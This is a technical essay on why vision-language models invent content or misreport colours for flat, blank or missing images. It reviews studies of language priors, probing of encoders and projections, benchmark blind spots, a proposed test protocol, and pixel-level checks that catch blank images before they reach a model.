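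Like any measure based on a cosine, S can also be small for outputs that are easy to tell apart. It is only 0.06 for the red and blue vectors 10u + v and 10u − v, although a probe separates them perfectly. If a faint pattern adds a perpendicular component of length 0.01 to an output of length 10, S is about 0.0003. A value near zero therefore shows that the pattern barely changes the output as a whole, but later stages may still be able to find it.

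Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity Function of Multimodal Vision-Language Models*, tested complete models instead. They generated images of filtered noise with contrasts from 0, which is a flat image, to 0.8, and asked questions such as "Is there a pattern on the image?" They fitted a curve to the share of "yes" answers and defined the threshold as the contrast where the curve reached 50 per cent. The 2026 journal version uses the same approach. The thresholds are plotted as curves, not listed as values, so only the comparisons between models are precise enough to report.

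In the first set of results, most of the four small open models tested were more sensitive than people to very fine patterns. Averaged over 25 wordings of the question, the curve for Qwen2.5-VL had a correlation of 0.85 with the human one, and LLaVA-1.5's had a correlation of 0.70. But the correlations calculated separately for each wording had a mean of −0.24 for both models. A few wordings with very high sensitivities may have dominated the averaged curves. The same image could evidently count as flat or patterned depending on whether the question mentioned a "pattern", a "motif" or a "spatial variation".

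Hernández-Cámara and colleagues also tested two encoders, CLIP and SigLIP 2, without a language model. For each image, they checked whether its embedding was closer to a text such as "a flat image" or one such as "an image with a pattern". Averaged over 20 pairs of texts, both encoders were more sensitive than the complete models in the study. This suggests that the complete models receive more information about faint patterns than their answers show, at least where they use similar encoders.

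The comparison depends on where each method sets the boundary between flat and patterned. If a perfectly flat image already lies closer to "an image with a pattern", the estimated threshold drops towards zero and the encoder appears extremely sensitive without detecting anything. The share of "pattern" answers at zero contrast would reveal this bias. For the complete models, it would also directly measure how often they misreport flat grey images.

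## How the language model turns weak visual evidence into a confident answer

Even when the encoder's output clearly marks an image as flat, the language model's answer also depends on the question, which by itself makes some words more likely than others. For example, the correct answer to "What animal is this?", asked about a flat grey square, is that the picture contains no animal. But people seldom ask this question unless there is an animal to see, so in ordinary text the answer is usually an animal's name.

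### A question that presupposes an animal

Suppose that the wording alone gives three possible openings for the reply scores of 2 for "dog", 1.5 for "cat" and 0 for "no animal". Softmax makes each probability proportional to e raised to the score, which gives 57, 35 and 8 per cent. The grey square is equally strong evidence against a dog and a cat, so suppose it raises the score for "no animal" by 1. The probabilities become about 51, 31 and 19 per cent. The image has more than doubled the probability of the right answer, but a model that picks the most likely opening still begins with "dog".

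Once the reply has begun with "dog", the model is likely to add a breed, a coat colour and a lawn. The reply reads as confidently if "dog" had a probability of 51 per cent as it would at 99 per cent, so a reader can't tell from the text how close the decision was.

The language prior is the set of scores that come from the wording alone. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) bases its version of the concept on a sentence with a blank, which a model fills in once using the image and once using only the text.

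Language models acquire such expectations before they process any picture. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes on text and then connected them to an image encoder. Text about the visual world improved the results, though the benefit soon levelled off. Perception depended more on the encoder and on later training with images than reasoning did. A language model can therefore learn from text what animal photographs contain and still need the encoder to detect whether a particular picture has an animal.

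### Answers without an image

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories, without any images. All the models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details, on average more than 60 per cent of the time. When asked to identify the celestial object in the missing image, GPT-4.1 named Saturn, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the Moon and Gemini 3 Pro named Mars.

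GPT-5 judged each reply, checking for signs of uncertainty or any mention of a missing image. Replies with neither counted as mirages. The mirage rate is therefore the share of replies without such a caveat, and a confident but vague reply counts as much as one that invents details.

Small changes to the prompt made mirages much more common. When the prompt also told models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most produced mirages 90 to 100 per cent of the time. Adding a line that listed the number of attachments as one also raised the rates sharply, even in the companies' own chat interfaces, where the models had noticed missing images more often. A flat image might have a similar effect, because its vectors also signal that something is attached.

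Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six published benchmarks. Without the images, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average. This ratio overstates how well they answer without images, because random guesses are sometimes right. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college subjects, GPT-5.1 answered 47.9 per cent of questions correctly without images (829 of 1,730) and 76.0 per cent with them, so it kept 63 per cent of its accuracy. If each question had four options, as Asadi and colleagues describe, random guessing would score 25 per cent, which is 33 per cent of the model's accuracy with images.

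They also tested whether telling the model that the image is missing affects its accuracy. In the first run, GPT-5.1 received the questions without images, and the prompt didn't mention their absence. In the second, the prompt said the image had been removed and asked for a best guess with a reason. Accuracy was lower in the second run on all three benchmarks. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher in the first run for 23, higher in the second for 5, and tied for 2.

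Asadi and colleagues infer that models operate in two modes. A model that is asked to guess reasons cautiously from the obvious clues in the question, while one that behaves as if it had a picture also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. They may be right, but the added sentences both revealed that the image was missing and asked for a guess, and either change could have lowered the score. The comparison also covers only one model, and they call their account of the mechanism inferential. If they are right, a flat image probably resembles the run in which the model was not told the image was missing, since the prompt gives no sign that the picture is useless.

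### Traces inside the language model

*Mirage Probes* extends the question to answers given with the image present. The researchers ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the with-image answer mirage-like if both runs gave the same answer in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts). They labelled it non-mirage-like if the run without the image produced a refusal or a statement of uncertainty about the missing picture. They set aside the remaining cases as ambiguous.

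This rule can mislabel a good answer. A model might guess "no" when asked about a fracture on an X-ray it hasn't been given, and then correctly find no fracture when given the X-ray. The two answers agree, so the second counts as mirage-like.

To keep the topic constant, the researchers had GPT-4o mini reword each question four times. When some wordings led to mirage-like answers and others to non-mirage-like ones, they took one of each and trained linear probes to tell them apart. These are the results for the running vectors to which each layer of the language model adds, with 50 per cent as chance:

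| Model and benchmark | Classifier using text only | Probe on vectors with the image | Probe on the change caused by the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, VQA-RAD | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MMMU-Pro | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MedXpertQA | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, VQA-RAD | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MMMU-Pro | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MedXpertQA | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

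The high scores in the last column are less impressive than they look, because that probe's input is closely related to its label. The label comes from comparing runs with and without the image, and the input is the difference between the vectors from those two conditions. The middle column is a fairer test, and it shows a clear signal for VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, but a weak one elsewhere.

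The researchers found no detectable signal in the image encoder or the projection and dropped both from the main analysis. For the paired questions, a probe on the encoder's output can't do better than chance, because both questions concern the same image and the encoder processes it without the question, so its output is identical for both. The researchers also used a larger set in which the images could differ. A null result there would tell us more, but they give no figures for it. So we can't conclude that the encoder had preserved the relevant content and the language model ignored it.

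The weaker results outside VQA-RAD led the researchers to propose two mechanisms. In textual bias, the model ignores the image and answers from the text. In the spurious image mechanism, it constructs false visual content in its internal vectors and answers as if that content came from a picture. Either could make the model answer "dog" when shown the grey square, but only the second would leave something dog-like among its visual representations.

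As evidence, they measured how much the question's text helps the model to find the correct answer a*:

PHI = log p(a* | question) − log p(a* | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis2.5-2B, this Prior Harnessing Index averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD. On average, the text of a radiology question made the right answer less likely, so a correct-looking mirage there would have to come from something other than the question text. The index correlated with mirage labels at −0.36 on VQA-RAD, −0.23 on MMMU-Pro and 0.14 on MedXpertQA.

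The difference between −0.36 and −0.23 is weak evidence for two separate mechanisms, and the benchmarks differ in many other ways. The researchers present the division as a hypothesis and leave causal tests, such as altering the internal vectors, to future work.

### Errors about colour, material and state

*When Visual Signals Mislead* (August 2026) traces most errors about an object's attributes to the visual signal rather than the language prior. The researchers asked three models 3,597 yes-or-no questions each, such as "Is the jacket leather?", for a total of 10,791 cases. The correct answer was always "no". Each model answered every question twice, once with the photograph and once with the grey square described earlier. Each time, the researchers subtracted the score for "no" from the score for "yes". They treated the result with the photograph as the visual signal and the result with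 the grey square as the prior.

They then computed Spearman rank correlations between each score and the errors. The error rates below combine their separate figures for colour, material and state:

| Model | Wrong "yes" answers | Correlation of errors with photograph score | Correlation of errors with grey score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25.5% | 0.755 | 0.177 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 26.0% | 0.760 | 0.066 |
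| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.7% | 0.835 | 0.066 |

The contrast looks decisive, but the photograph score is the model's whole decision, with the prior included. The model answers "yes" when that score is positive and "no" when it is negative, so the score can't fail to correlate with the errors. If a fraction p of the answers are wrong, the rank correlation must be

√(3p(1 − p))

apart from ties. With the error rates in the table, this gives 0.755, 0.760 and 0.835, exactly the published values. These correlations therefore contain no information beyond the error rates. The study's own equations treat the photograph score as the sum of the prior and the image's contribution, so subtracting the grey score first would give a fairer comparison.

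Another of its arguments has the same flaw. In 278 colour cases, the grey score favoured "yes" and the photograph score favoured "no". None of these cases ended in an error, but none could have, because a negative photograph score means that the model answered "no".

The low correlations for the grey score do show, though, that a model's answer over a grey square is a poor guide to which photographs it will get wrong. Colour is a partial exception. Across 49 colour words, those with a higher average grey score also had more false "yes" answers, with a correlation of 0.420, compared with 0.034 for materials. A decision rule that subtracts part of the grey score also reduced errors about colour.

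The language model's prior expectations could matter far more for flat images than for photographs. A photograph of a denim jacket contains evidence that can outweigh an expectation of leather, but a grey square shows only that there is no jacket, so nothing in it favours denim over leather.

### Is a blank image the same as no image?

Using the grey score to measure the prior assumes that a blank image has no effect of its own. The practice began because many older models were built to receive visual features along with the text. *How to Adapt Pre-trained Vision-and-Language Models to a Text-only Input?* (2022) describes one solution, which is to run an object detector on a black image and pass the features of 36 "detections" to the model. The model then gets the kind of input it had in training, supposedly without any information in it.

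*Controlling for Stereotypes in Multimodal Language Model Evaluation* (Malik and Johansson, 2023) compared black images with white noise. Three older models had to complete sentences such as "The color of this banana is" for 109 objects with a typical colour. Malik and Johansson generally saw no major differences between the two kinds of dummy image, and report figures only for the black ones.

Those figures show that a black image is not neutral, though its effect varied between models. It overrode the prior in FLAVA, the newest of the three, which answered "black" in 92 per cent of cases. That answer correctly describes the flat image, even though the sentence mentions a banana. The prior stayed largely intact in LXMERT, which kept the answer it had given for the normal photograph in 87 per cent of cases, but in only 47 per cent for objects with no typical colour.

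Similar results for grey, black, white and noisy images don't rule out an effect of the image on the answer either. *When Visual Signals Mislead* reports correlations above 0.90 between these results, and agreement with a text-only run for Qwen and InternVL. But shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change a correlation. If a grey square lowered every yes-minus-no score by 3, the scores would still correlate perfectly with the text-only scores, even though many answers would change from "yes" to "no".

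A few studies compare blank and missing images directly. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) includes such a comparison in a test of possessive words:

| Model | No image | Empty image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.3% | 63.3% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 65.7% | 63.3% | 39.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 39.1% | 42.2% | 48.4% |
| Ovis2-4B | 2.3% | 7.0% | 31.2% |
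| Ovis2-8B | 48.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Nearly all the scores are consistent with a test of 128 items. If so, GPT-4o's score fell by nine items, and the scores for Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Scout changed by three or four. Chance could explain these changes, but not Ovis2-8B's drop to zero. A score of exactly zero looks more like the result of refusals or unusable replies than of bad guesses.

*Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) tested substitutes for a question's missing picture, including all-black and all-white images. In most cases they gave negligible gains over text alone. In some settings they reduced accuracy and made the models' confidence a worse guide to whether an answer was right.

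The sharpest difference between showing a model a grey image and showing it no image comes from a driving simulator. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control* (De Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose an action, using the same prompt with the real view of the road, a uniform mid-grey image, random noise and no image. SmolVLM, a small open model, chose the same action for grey as for the real road in 90.3 per cent of frames, but with no image it did so in only 9.7 per cent.

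SmolVLM responded to a grey image almost as it did to a picture of a road, but very differently when it had no image. However, it gave the same action for nearly every picture, and in a related test a single choice made up 89 per cent of its replies. The presence of an image probably triggered that action, whatever the image showed.

Other models behaved differently. Qwen2.5-VL-72B and MiniCPM-V-4.5 each answered "STOP" to all 432 grey, noisy and missing views. Cosmos3, a reasoning model with 33 billion parameters, chose "SLOW" for grey and "STOP" for noise. Judging by its agreement scores, it probably also chose "SLOW" when there was no image. De Curtò and colleagues take its different responses to grey and noise as evidence of low-level sensitivity to the image. Identical actions don't prove that a model confused its inputs, because stopping is sensible whenever no road is visible.

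A grey or black image is thus an acceptable substitute for a missing one only after a check on the particular model and question.

### From missing images to flat ones

In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) also used black images to test 14 more recent models. They paired questions with the matching image, an unrelated image from the same field, an unrelated image from another field, or a black image of the same size. Each condition made up about a quarter of the 19,004 records. They report the share of all records in which the image didn't fit the question but the model answered without expressing uncertainty. This share can't exceed about 75 per cent, because the total includes the records with matching images.

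The results don't include a separate rate for black images, but the totals are enough to calculate the minimum share answered without hedging. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4 reached 72.6 per cent, 2.4 points below the maximum. Black images account for 25 points, so even if all its cautious replies had been to black images, it would have answered about 90 per cent of them without hedging (22.6 of 25 points). The same calculation gives a minimum of 94 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 29 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, the most cautious of the 14 models.

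These minimums count answers given without hedging, which may not describe invented scenes. GPT-4o mini checked the replies only for uncertainty, so a confident statement that the picture was black may have counted against a model. Five of the ten question sets were multiple-choice, where the whole reply may be a single letter.

When a second prompt asked for a label as well as an answer, Qwen2.5-VL-72B correctly labelled 88.7 per cent of the records as related, unrelated or blank. Even if all its mistakes were on black images, it labelled about 55 per cent of those correctly. Under the ordinary prompt, it had answered at least 94 per cent of the black images without hedging. So for at least about half of the black images, it gave an unhedged answer under the ordinary prompt and the correct label under the second. The information that these images were blank reached the language model, so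 it is hard to blame the unhedged answers on a loss in the encoder.

Confident descriptions of missing images are well documented across several companies' models. The evidence for flat images comes mainly from tests that pair black pictures with questions about other pictures, or that ask for a driving action in response to grey frames. That a model would name an animal in a red or blue square is inferred from these cases. It may be more or less likely to do so than when the image is missing, since the presence of image vectors may encourage a description, while their uniformity may help the model recognise that there is nothing to describe. *Mirage Probes* doesn't resolve this, because its labels come from ordinary pictures and missing ones.

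## How to find the blind spot and locate its cause

Anyone with access to a model can test it on flat images with a short script and about one or two thousand requests. Each request contains an image of a single colour and a question about what it shows, and the script counts each kind of misreport.

### Images and controls

| Input | Suggested values | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Flat colours | Black, white, mid-grey (128, 128, 128), warm grey (123, 117, 104), red, green, blue, yellow, orange, purple, pink, brown | Whether the fault depends on the colour |
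| Contrast ramp | Noise or stripes on grey, from zero contrast upwards | How strong a pattern must be before the model reports it |
| Aligned checkerboard | Black and white squares, each filling one patch | Whether the model can compare flat patches |
| Shifted checkerboard | The same board moved by half a patch in both directions | Whether patch borders matter |
| Flat colour with a small cross | A cross a tenth of the picture wide | Whether the absence of objects causes the fault |
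| No image | The same prompt alone | What the model answers from the wording |

The test includes the two greys because warm grey normalises to almost zero in CLIP, and mid-grey does in SigLIP and Qwen3-VL. If a model fails only on the grey that is near zero for its own encoder, normalisation is the likely cause.

Test squares with sides of 224, 448 and 896 pixels need no padding at the usual patch sizes, because these lengths are multiples of 14, 16, 28 and 32. A 500-pixel square does need padding, so it tests that case. A plain PNG, a PNG with a transparency channel and a JPEG cover the common file formats. JPEG converts colours to another colour space and back, and rounding typically turns pure red into (254, 0, 0). This change is harmless, but a decoder that mishandles transparency can replace the colour altogether.

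The contrast ramp can follow Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, who used 160 contrast levels and gave their curve for the share of "yes" answers at contrast c this form:

P(c) = 1 − e^(−(c/α)^β)

Here α sets the position of the curve and β its steepness. At zero contrast the formula gives P = 0, so it assumes that the model never reports a pattern in a flat image. Adding a false-alarm rate g removes the assumption:

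P(c) = g + (1 − g)(1 − e^(−(c/α)^β))

If a model answers "yes" for 30 per cent of the images in which it detects no pattern (g = 0.3), its share of "yes" answers reaches 50 per cent when it detects the pattern in only 29 per cent of images. The original threshold would make such a model look more sensitive than it is.

In the aligned checkerboard, neighbouring patches have opposite colours. In the shifted one, every patch is half black and half white, so all patches have the same average colour and differ only in how the black and white are arranged. Testing encoders that merge 2 by 2 blocks of patches, as Qwen3-VL does, also requires a board with squares twice as wide. On a closed model, the published "patch" may be only a billing unit, and resizing may move the patch borders, so a null result means little.

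### Questions and scoring

Each image needs an open question, such as "What does this image show?", and a forced choice between colour names, "no image was sent" and "none of these". The order of the options should vary.

Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, provide the best evidence that both kinds of question are necessary. They tested seven open models on ordinary benchmarks while removing more and more of the picture. Their "no image" condition is actually a flat-image test. According to the appendix, the models received an all-black picture because some of them don't accept a prompt without one.

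On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, the models could answer "yes", "no" or "unknown". On AMBER, they described the picture freely, and an automatic scorer checked the descriptions for objects that the original photograph didn't contain.

| Model | "Yes" to an object in a black picture | Open descriptions with an unsupported object |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% | 78.8% |
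| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0% | 5.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0% | 64.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 36% | 99.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0% | 0.0% |
| Molmo-7B | Under 1% | 0.0% |

Qwen3-VL-8B correctly said that none of the objects was in the black picture, but it apparently invented objects in nearly all its open descriptions. A tester who asked only one kind of question would judge the model either faultless or hopeless.

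The open scores need careful interpretation because the scorer compared replies with the original photographs, not the black picture. Qwen3-VL-8B's descriptions covered 13.4 per cent of the content annotated in those photographs, so it must have named ordinary objects, some of which happened to match. Gemma's covered none, and its score of 99.9 per cent could come from a stock reply containing one word that the scorer counts as an object. Lan and colleagues warn that the scorer may have affected the extreme results. The zeros for InternVL3 and Molmo could come from correct replies or nearly empty ones.

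A person should read at least a sample of the replies, and the tester should record separate rates for wrong colours, "no image" replies and invented content. Before scoring colours, the tester needs to list the acceptable names for each one. "Crimson" can count as red, for example, and the tester has to decide whether "pink" is acceptable for magenta.

A reply can contain two kinds of misreport or be only partly wrong. For a plain white image, "A white page with a small logo" is right about the colour but includes a logo that isn't there. Unusable replies need to be counted separately so that they aren't mistaken for errors of perception.

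The wording of the prompt also affects the answers, so five wordings are a reasonable minimum for testing. In the contrast tests, the InternVL2.5 models changed their answers a great deal from one wording to another, while LLaVA-1.5-7B was steadier.

### What a clean run proves

Suppose a model makes no errors in 60 independent trials. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)^60. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

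(1 − p)^60 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049

A model that makes no errors in 60 trials may still get about one flat image in 20 wrong. When there are no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. A single error in 60 raises the limit to 7.7 per cent, and it takes 299 trials without an error to bring it below 1 per cent.

The 5 per cent limit on the error rate assumes 60 independent trials. Sending the same red square 60 times to a model with random sampling switched off counts as only one trial. Combining four sizes, three formats and five wordings gives 60 different trials for each colour, but these are still related, so the true limit is somewhat higher than 5 per cent. Spreading 60 trials over all twelve colours would leave only five for each, and five correct answers out of five about warm grey are compatible with an error rate of 45 per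 cent.

When each flat image is paired with a counterpart that has a cross, only the pairs in which the model misreads exactly one image help show whether the cross makes a difference. If there are six such pairs and the flat image is the one misread in all six, chance would produce a split that lopsided, in either direction, only 3 per cent of the time.

### Checking each stage

With an open model, the tester can follow a failing image through the system and find where the colour disappears.

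The first check is that each channel's smallest and largest values in the decoded pixels are equal and match the intended colour. The second is that the array entering the encoder contains the values expected from the published means and standard deviations, for example (1, −1, −1) for red in SigLIP. Undefined values, or an array close to −1 whatever the colour, indicate a software fault, and no further checks are needed.

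Testing the encoder's output requires a linear probe, but a handful of flat colours is too few for a meaningful test. With 1,024 numbers per vector, a linear classifier can normally fit any labelling of up to 1,025 images, so it would separate twelve colours perfectly even if the labels were random. The probe should learn from about a thousand colours and then predict the red, green and blue values of colours that weren't in its training set. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) adds a useful control, a second probe trained on shuffled labels, which should fail.

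They probed several models at the encoder, after the projection and at the language model's output, and compared the probes with the written answers. These are their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Task | Encoder | After projection | Language model's output | Written answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% | 6.6% |
| Bird species | 92.2% | 87.3% | 34.1% | 34.6% | 6.6% |
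| Counting objects | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 25% |
| Relative position | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 25% |

For dogs and birds, the projection preserved the information, but the model's answers did not reflect it. Chandhok and colleagues blame the training data, in which only 0.17 per cent of the examples concerned dog breeds. Flat-colour images are probably rare in such data too, so the same explanation could apply to them.

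The last row shows how a probe can mislead. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder represents position poorly, but the model's written answers were more accurate than the encoder's probe. Guessing doesn't explain the difference, since a language model without the picture scored 25.6 per cent. The answers can't contain more information about the picture than the encoder passed on, so the probe must have missed some of it. This is probably because Chandhok and colleagues averaged all the patch vectors before probing, which can lose positions but should keep a flat colour.

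Studies of the projection itself report results that seem to conflict but can both be true. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, found that 40 to 60 per cent of an image's nearest neighbours changed after projection. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that probe performance fell by less than 2 per cent in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. Neighbours can change without any loss of information. For example, among the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the nearest neighbour of (0, 0) is (1, 0). Multiplying every first coordinate by 3 makes it (0, 2), and dividing by 3 restores the original points. A probe is therefore the better test of whether a colour is still there. However, Li and colleagues also found information loss when they tried to reconstruct the original vectors, and models struggled where that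 loss was high.

Probes can also be used inside the language model. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) uses separate probes for the image positions and the question positions, which could show whether information about the colour moves from the first to the second. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) treats information that is readable in the encoder but not in the language model as evidence of a faulty hand-off between the two. That interpretation is reasonable, but the language model may instead store the information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

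| Input to the encoder | Probe on encoder output | Probe after projection | Answer | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or undefined | Any result | Any result | Wrong | Decoding, rescaling or normalisation |
| Correct | Chance | Chance | Wrong | The encoder lost the colour, or the probe is too simple |
| Correct | Good | Chance | Wrong | The projection lost the colour or made it hard to read |
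| Correct | Good | Good | Wrong, with the same probabilities for red and blue squares | The language model doesn't use the colour |
| Correct | Good | Good | Wrong, but the probabilities shift with the colour | The language prior outweighs the colour |
| Correct | Good | Good | Right with a cross, wrong without | The language model mishandles pictures without objects |
| Correct | Chance | Chance | Right | The probe is faulty |

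In Qwen3-VL, a poor probe result on the last encoder layer isn't conclusive, because the language model also receives vectors from earlier layers. Another check is to retrain everything except the encoder and see whether the answers improve. They did in Nam and colleagues' eye examination, where the encoder was probably frozen.

### Encoder and answer compared

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grid2Matrix*, made this kind of comparison with patterns of flat squares. Their images are 512 by 512 pixels and contain a grid of solid cells. The model receives a key, such as white = 0, red = 1 and blue = 2, and has to write out the grid as numbers. The researchers also trained probes on the frozen encoders of two open models, before the step that merges patches. With three colours, guessing gets 33 per cent of cells right:

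| Grid | Qwen3-VL-8B, answer | InternVL3.5-8B, answer | Qwen3-VL-8B, probe | InternVL3.5-8B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99.8% | 100% | – | – |
| 6 × 6 | 69.6% | 97.9% | – | – |
| 12 × 12 | 34.6% | 35.7% | – | – |
| 32 × 32 | – | – | 100% | 100% |
| 48 × 48 | – | – | 72.3% | 98.8% |
| 64 × 64 | – | – | 54.8% | 69.3% |

The written answers were close to guesswork at 144 cells, while the probes recovered all 1,024 cells of a much denser grid. The encoders clearly kept the colours, but it is less clear that the language models failed to receive them, because they had the harder task. The probe, a small two-layer network, learned from 8,000 labelled grids and classified each cell separately. The language model had no such training and had to write the numbers in order. Its errors generally increased towards the right and the bottom, as expected if it was losing its place.

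The table's results for 3 by 3 grids are more relevant to flat images. Each cell in these grids is about 170 pixels wide, and the two models got at least 99.3 per cent of cells right even with ten colours. So both can identify large flat areas when the prompt lists the possible colours. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a single-cell grid, which would have been a flat image.

White was the easiest colour for the probes, but at 9 by 9 and 12 by 12 the written answers were much worse on white and best on green and yellow. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the language model learns to ignore white because it is usually empty background in documents and screenshots. If they are right, models do badly on blank white pages for reasons unrelated to the encoder.

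Their results also count against the forum user's explanation for the misread checkerboard. At 32 by 32, every cell fills exactly one patch, and the probes made no errors. Cells that crossed patch borders were harder to recover. The encoders tested were not OpenAI's, but the results suggest that the shifted board should be harder to read.

A tester should probe the version of the encoder inside the vision-language model, because further training can change the result. Qwen3-VL-8B builds on the SigLIP 2 encoder, which in its original form got 75.4 per cent of cells right at 32 by 32. After Alibaba trained it further as part of the model, it got all of them right.

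*Grid2Matrix* also shows why unusable replies should be counted separately. GPT-5-mini scored 0.0 per cent on 32 by 32 grids, far below chance, so its replies were probably incomplete or impossible to parse. The test's limit of 2,048 tokens allows only two per cell.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) applied a similar comparison to photographs. Zhang blurred the part of each picture that the question was about and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they barely changed on 83 samples. On those samples, linear probes on six models' encoders distinguished blurred from clean pictures with 72 to 79 per cent accuracy, but the most likely answer changed in only 2 to 11 per cent of cases.

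Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71. Much of that gap results from his method. A useless probe would be right half the time, so it would produce a gap of 0.5 if the answers never changed. He also chose the samples because one model's output had hardly changed. The probes show that the encoders register the blur, but the size of the gap is not very informative.

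When he blurred the whole picture, only 6 per cent of samples stayed below his threshold for a noticeable change, compared with 41.5 per cent for the local blur. So Qwen3-VL-8B, the model in that comparison, does respond when nearly all detail disappears, which is closer to the case of a flat image.

### Closed models

A tester using a closed API can decode the file before sending it but can't inspect the resized picture, the normalised values, the encoder's vectors or the projection. Chandhok and colleagues left out GPT-4V and Gemini for this reason. Not every API gives access to answer probabilities, and without them it is hard to tell whether the colour was overridden or never used. The provider may also change the resizing or the model, so each result needs a date and a model version.

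A user can confirm from the number of input tokens that the request included a picture. If the answers to red and blue squares differ consistently, the colour reached the language model. If the answers are the same, nobody outside the company can tell whether the encoder lost the colour or the language model didn't use it.

### Why benchmark scores miss the fault

A model that fails on all five flat images in a 1,000-image benchmark loses only half a percentage point, and many benchmarks contain no flat images. Similarly, olmOCR 2's score didn't change when its developers fixed its problem with blank pages.

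Accuracy also falls only modestly when a picture loses most of its content. The seven models in Lan and colleagues' study scored between 94 and 98 per cent on POPE with full photographs, 85 to 89 per cent with the top half of each picture black, and 76 to 81 per cent with three quarters black. For two models, deleting three quarters of the image tokens lowered accuracy by only about 3 points.

Lan and colleagues attribute this to coarse visual cues, redundancy and language priors. The scoring contributes too. On POPE the right answer is "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, so

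accuracy ≈ ½ (share of "yes" questions right) + ½ (share of "no" questions right)

A model that sees less answers "no" more often, which barely lowers its accuracy on the half of the questions where "no" is correct. In a test that also allowed "unknown" as an answer, blacking out three quarters of the picture cut LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 92 to 61 per cent on questions where "yes" was correct, but left it at about 95 per cent where "no" was correct. Its overall accuracy fell only from 94 to 78 per cent.

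Under the formula, a model that always answers "no" about an entirely black picture scores 50 per cent. All its answers are correct for the black picture, but the benchmark marks half of them wrong because it still uses the answer key for the original photographs. Gemma 3 also scored 50 per cent, although it answered "yes" for 36 per cent of the objects when shown a black picture.

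## Workarounds and repairs in deployed systems

A developer who finds the fault can often work around it without changing the model, because ordinary software can recognise a flat image with certainty and read its colour exactly, though near-flat images are harder to handle. Most published repairs concern photographs or damaged documents, so they give only indirect evidence about flat images.

### Checking the pixels first

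The simplest check compares the smallest and largest values in each colour channel. If they are equal in all three channels, the image is flat, and the program can respond without calling the model. This check needs no tolerance, because a flat image stays flat when saved as a JPEG, even if its colour shifts by a level.

The check takes a fraction of a second and saves the cost of the request. Claude's newer models turn a 1920 by 1080 screenshot into 2,691 tokens. At Anthropic's stated price of $4 per million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, a thousand blank screenshots cost about $10.76.

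The program has to test the colour channels separately. The usual greyscale conversion turns both pure red and the green (0, 130, 0) into level 76, so a red page with text in that green would pass as flat. Transparency can also hide content. In a PNG of black letters on a transparent background, every pixel may be (0, 0, 0), with the letters stored only in the transparency channel. The program should place the picture on a contrasting background, such as white, before checking it.

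Blank scans fail the exact check because of paper grain and sensor noise, so a developer might use the standard deviation instead. Suppose that an A4 page scanned at 200 dots per inch has 1,654 × 2,339 pixels, or 3.87 million. The paper averages level 235, with noise of standard deviation 3. The page has one faint line of 60 characters, whose ink covers 5,000 pixels and is 30 levels darker than the paper. The ink's share of the page is f = 0.0013, and the standard deviation becomes

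√(3² + f(1 − f) × 30²) = √(9 + 1.16) = 3.19

Real blank sheets can easily differ by more than 0.19, and a developer who wants to catch the noisier ones might set the threshold at 4. That threshold also discards the page with the faint line, as well as any page with a line of the same size that is less than about 74 levels darker than the paper. The same line in solid black gives 8.96, so the page is kept.

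The range is more sensitive to a small mark than the standard deviation is. In this example, noise alone gives a range of about 30 levels, and the faint line widens it to about 55. A speck of dust can widen it even more, so many blank pages would still go to the model. Each of those pages wastes a request, but relying on the standard deviation can lose one of the user's pages.

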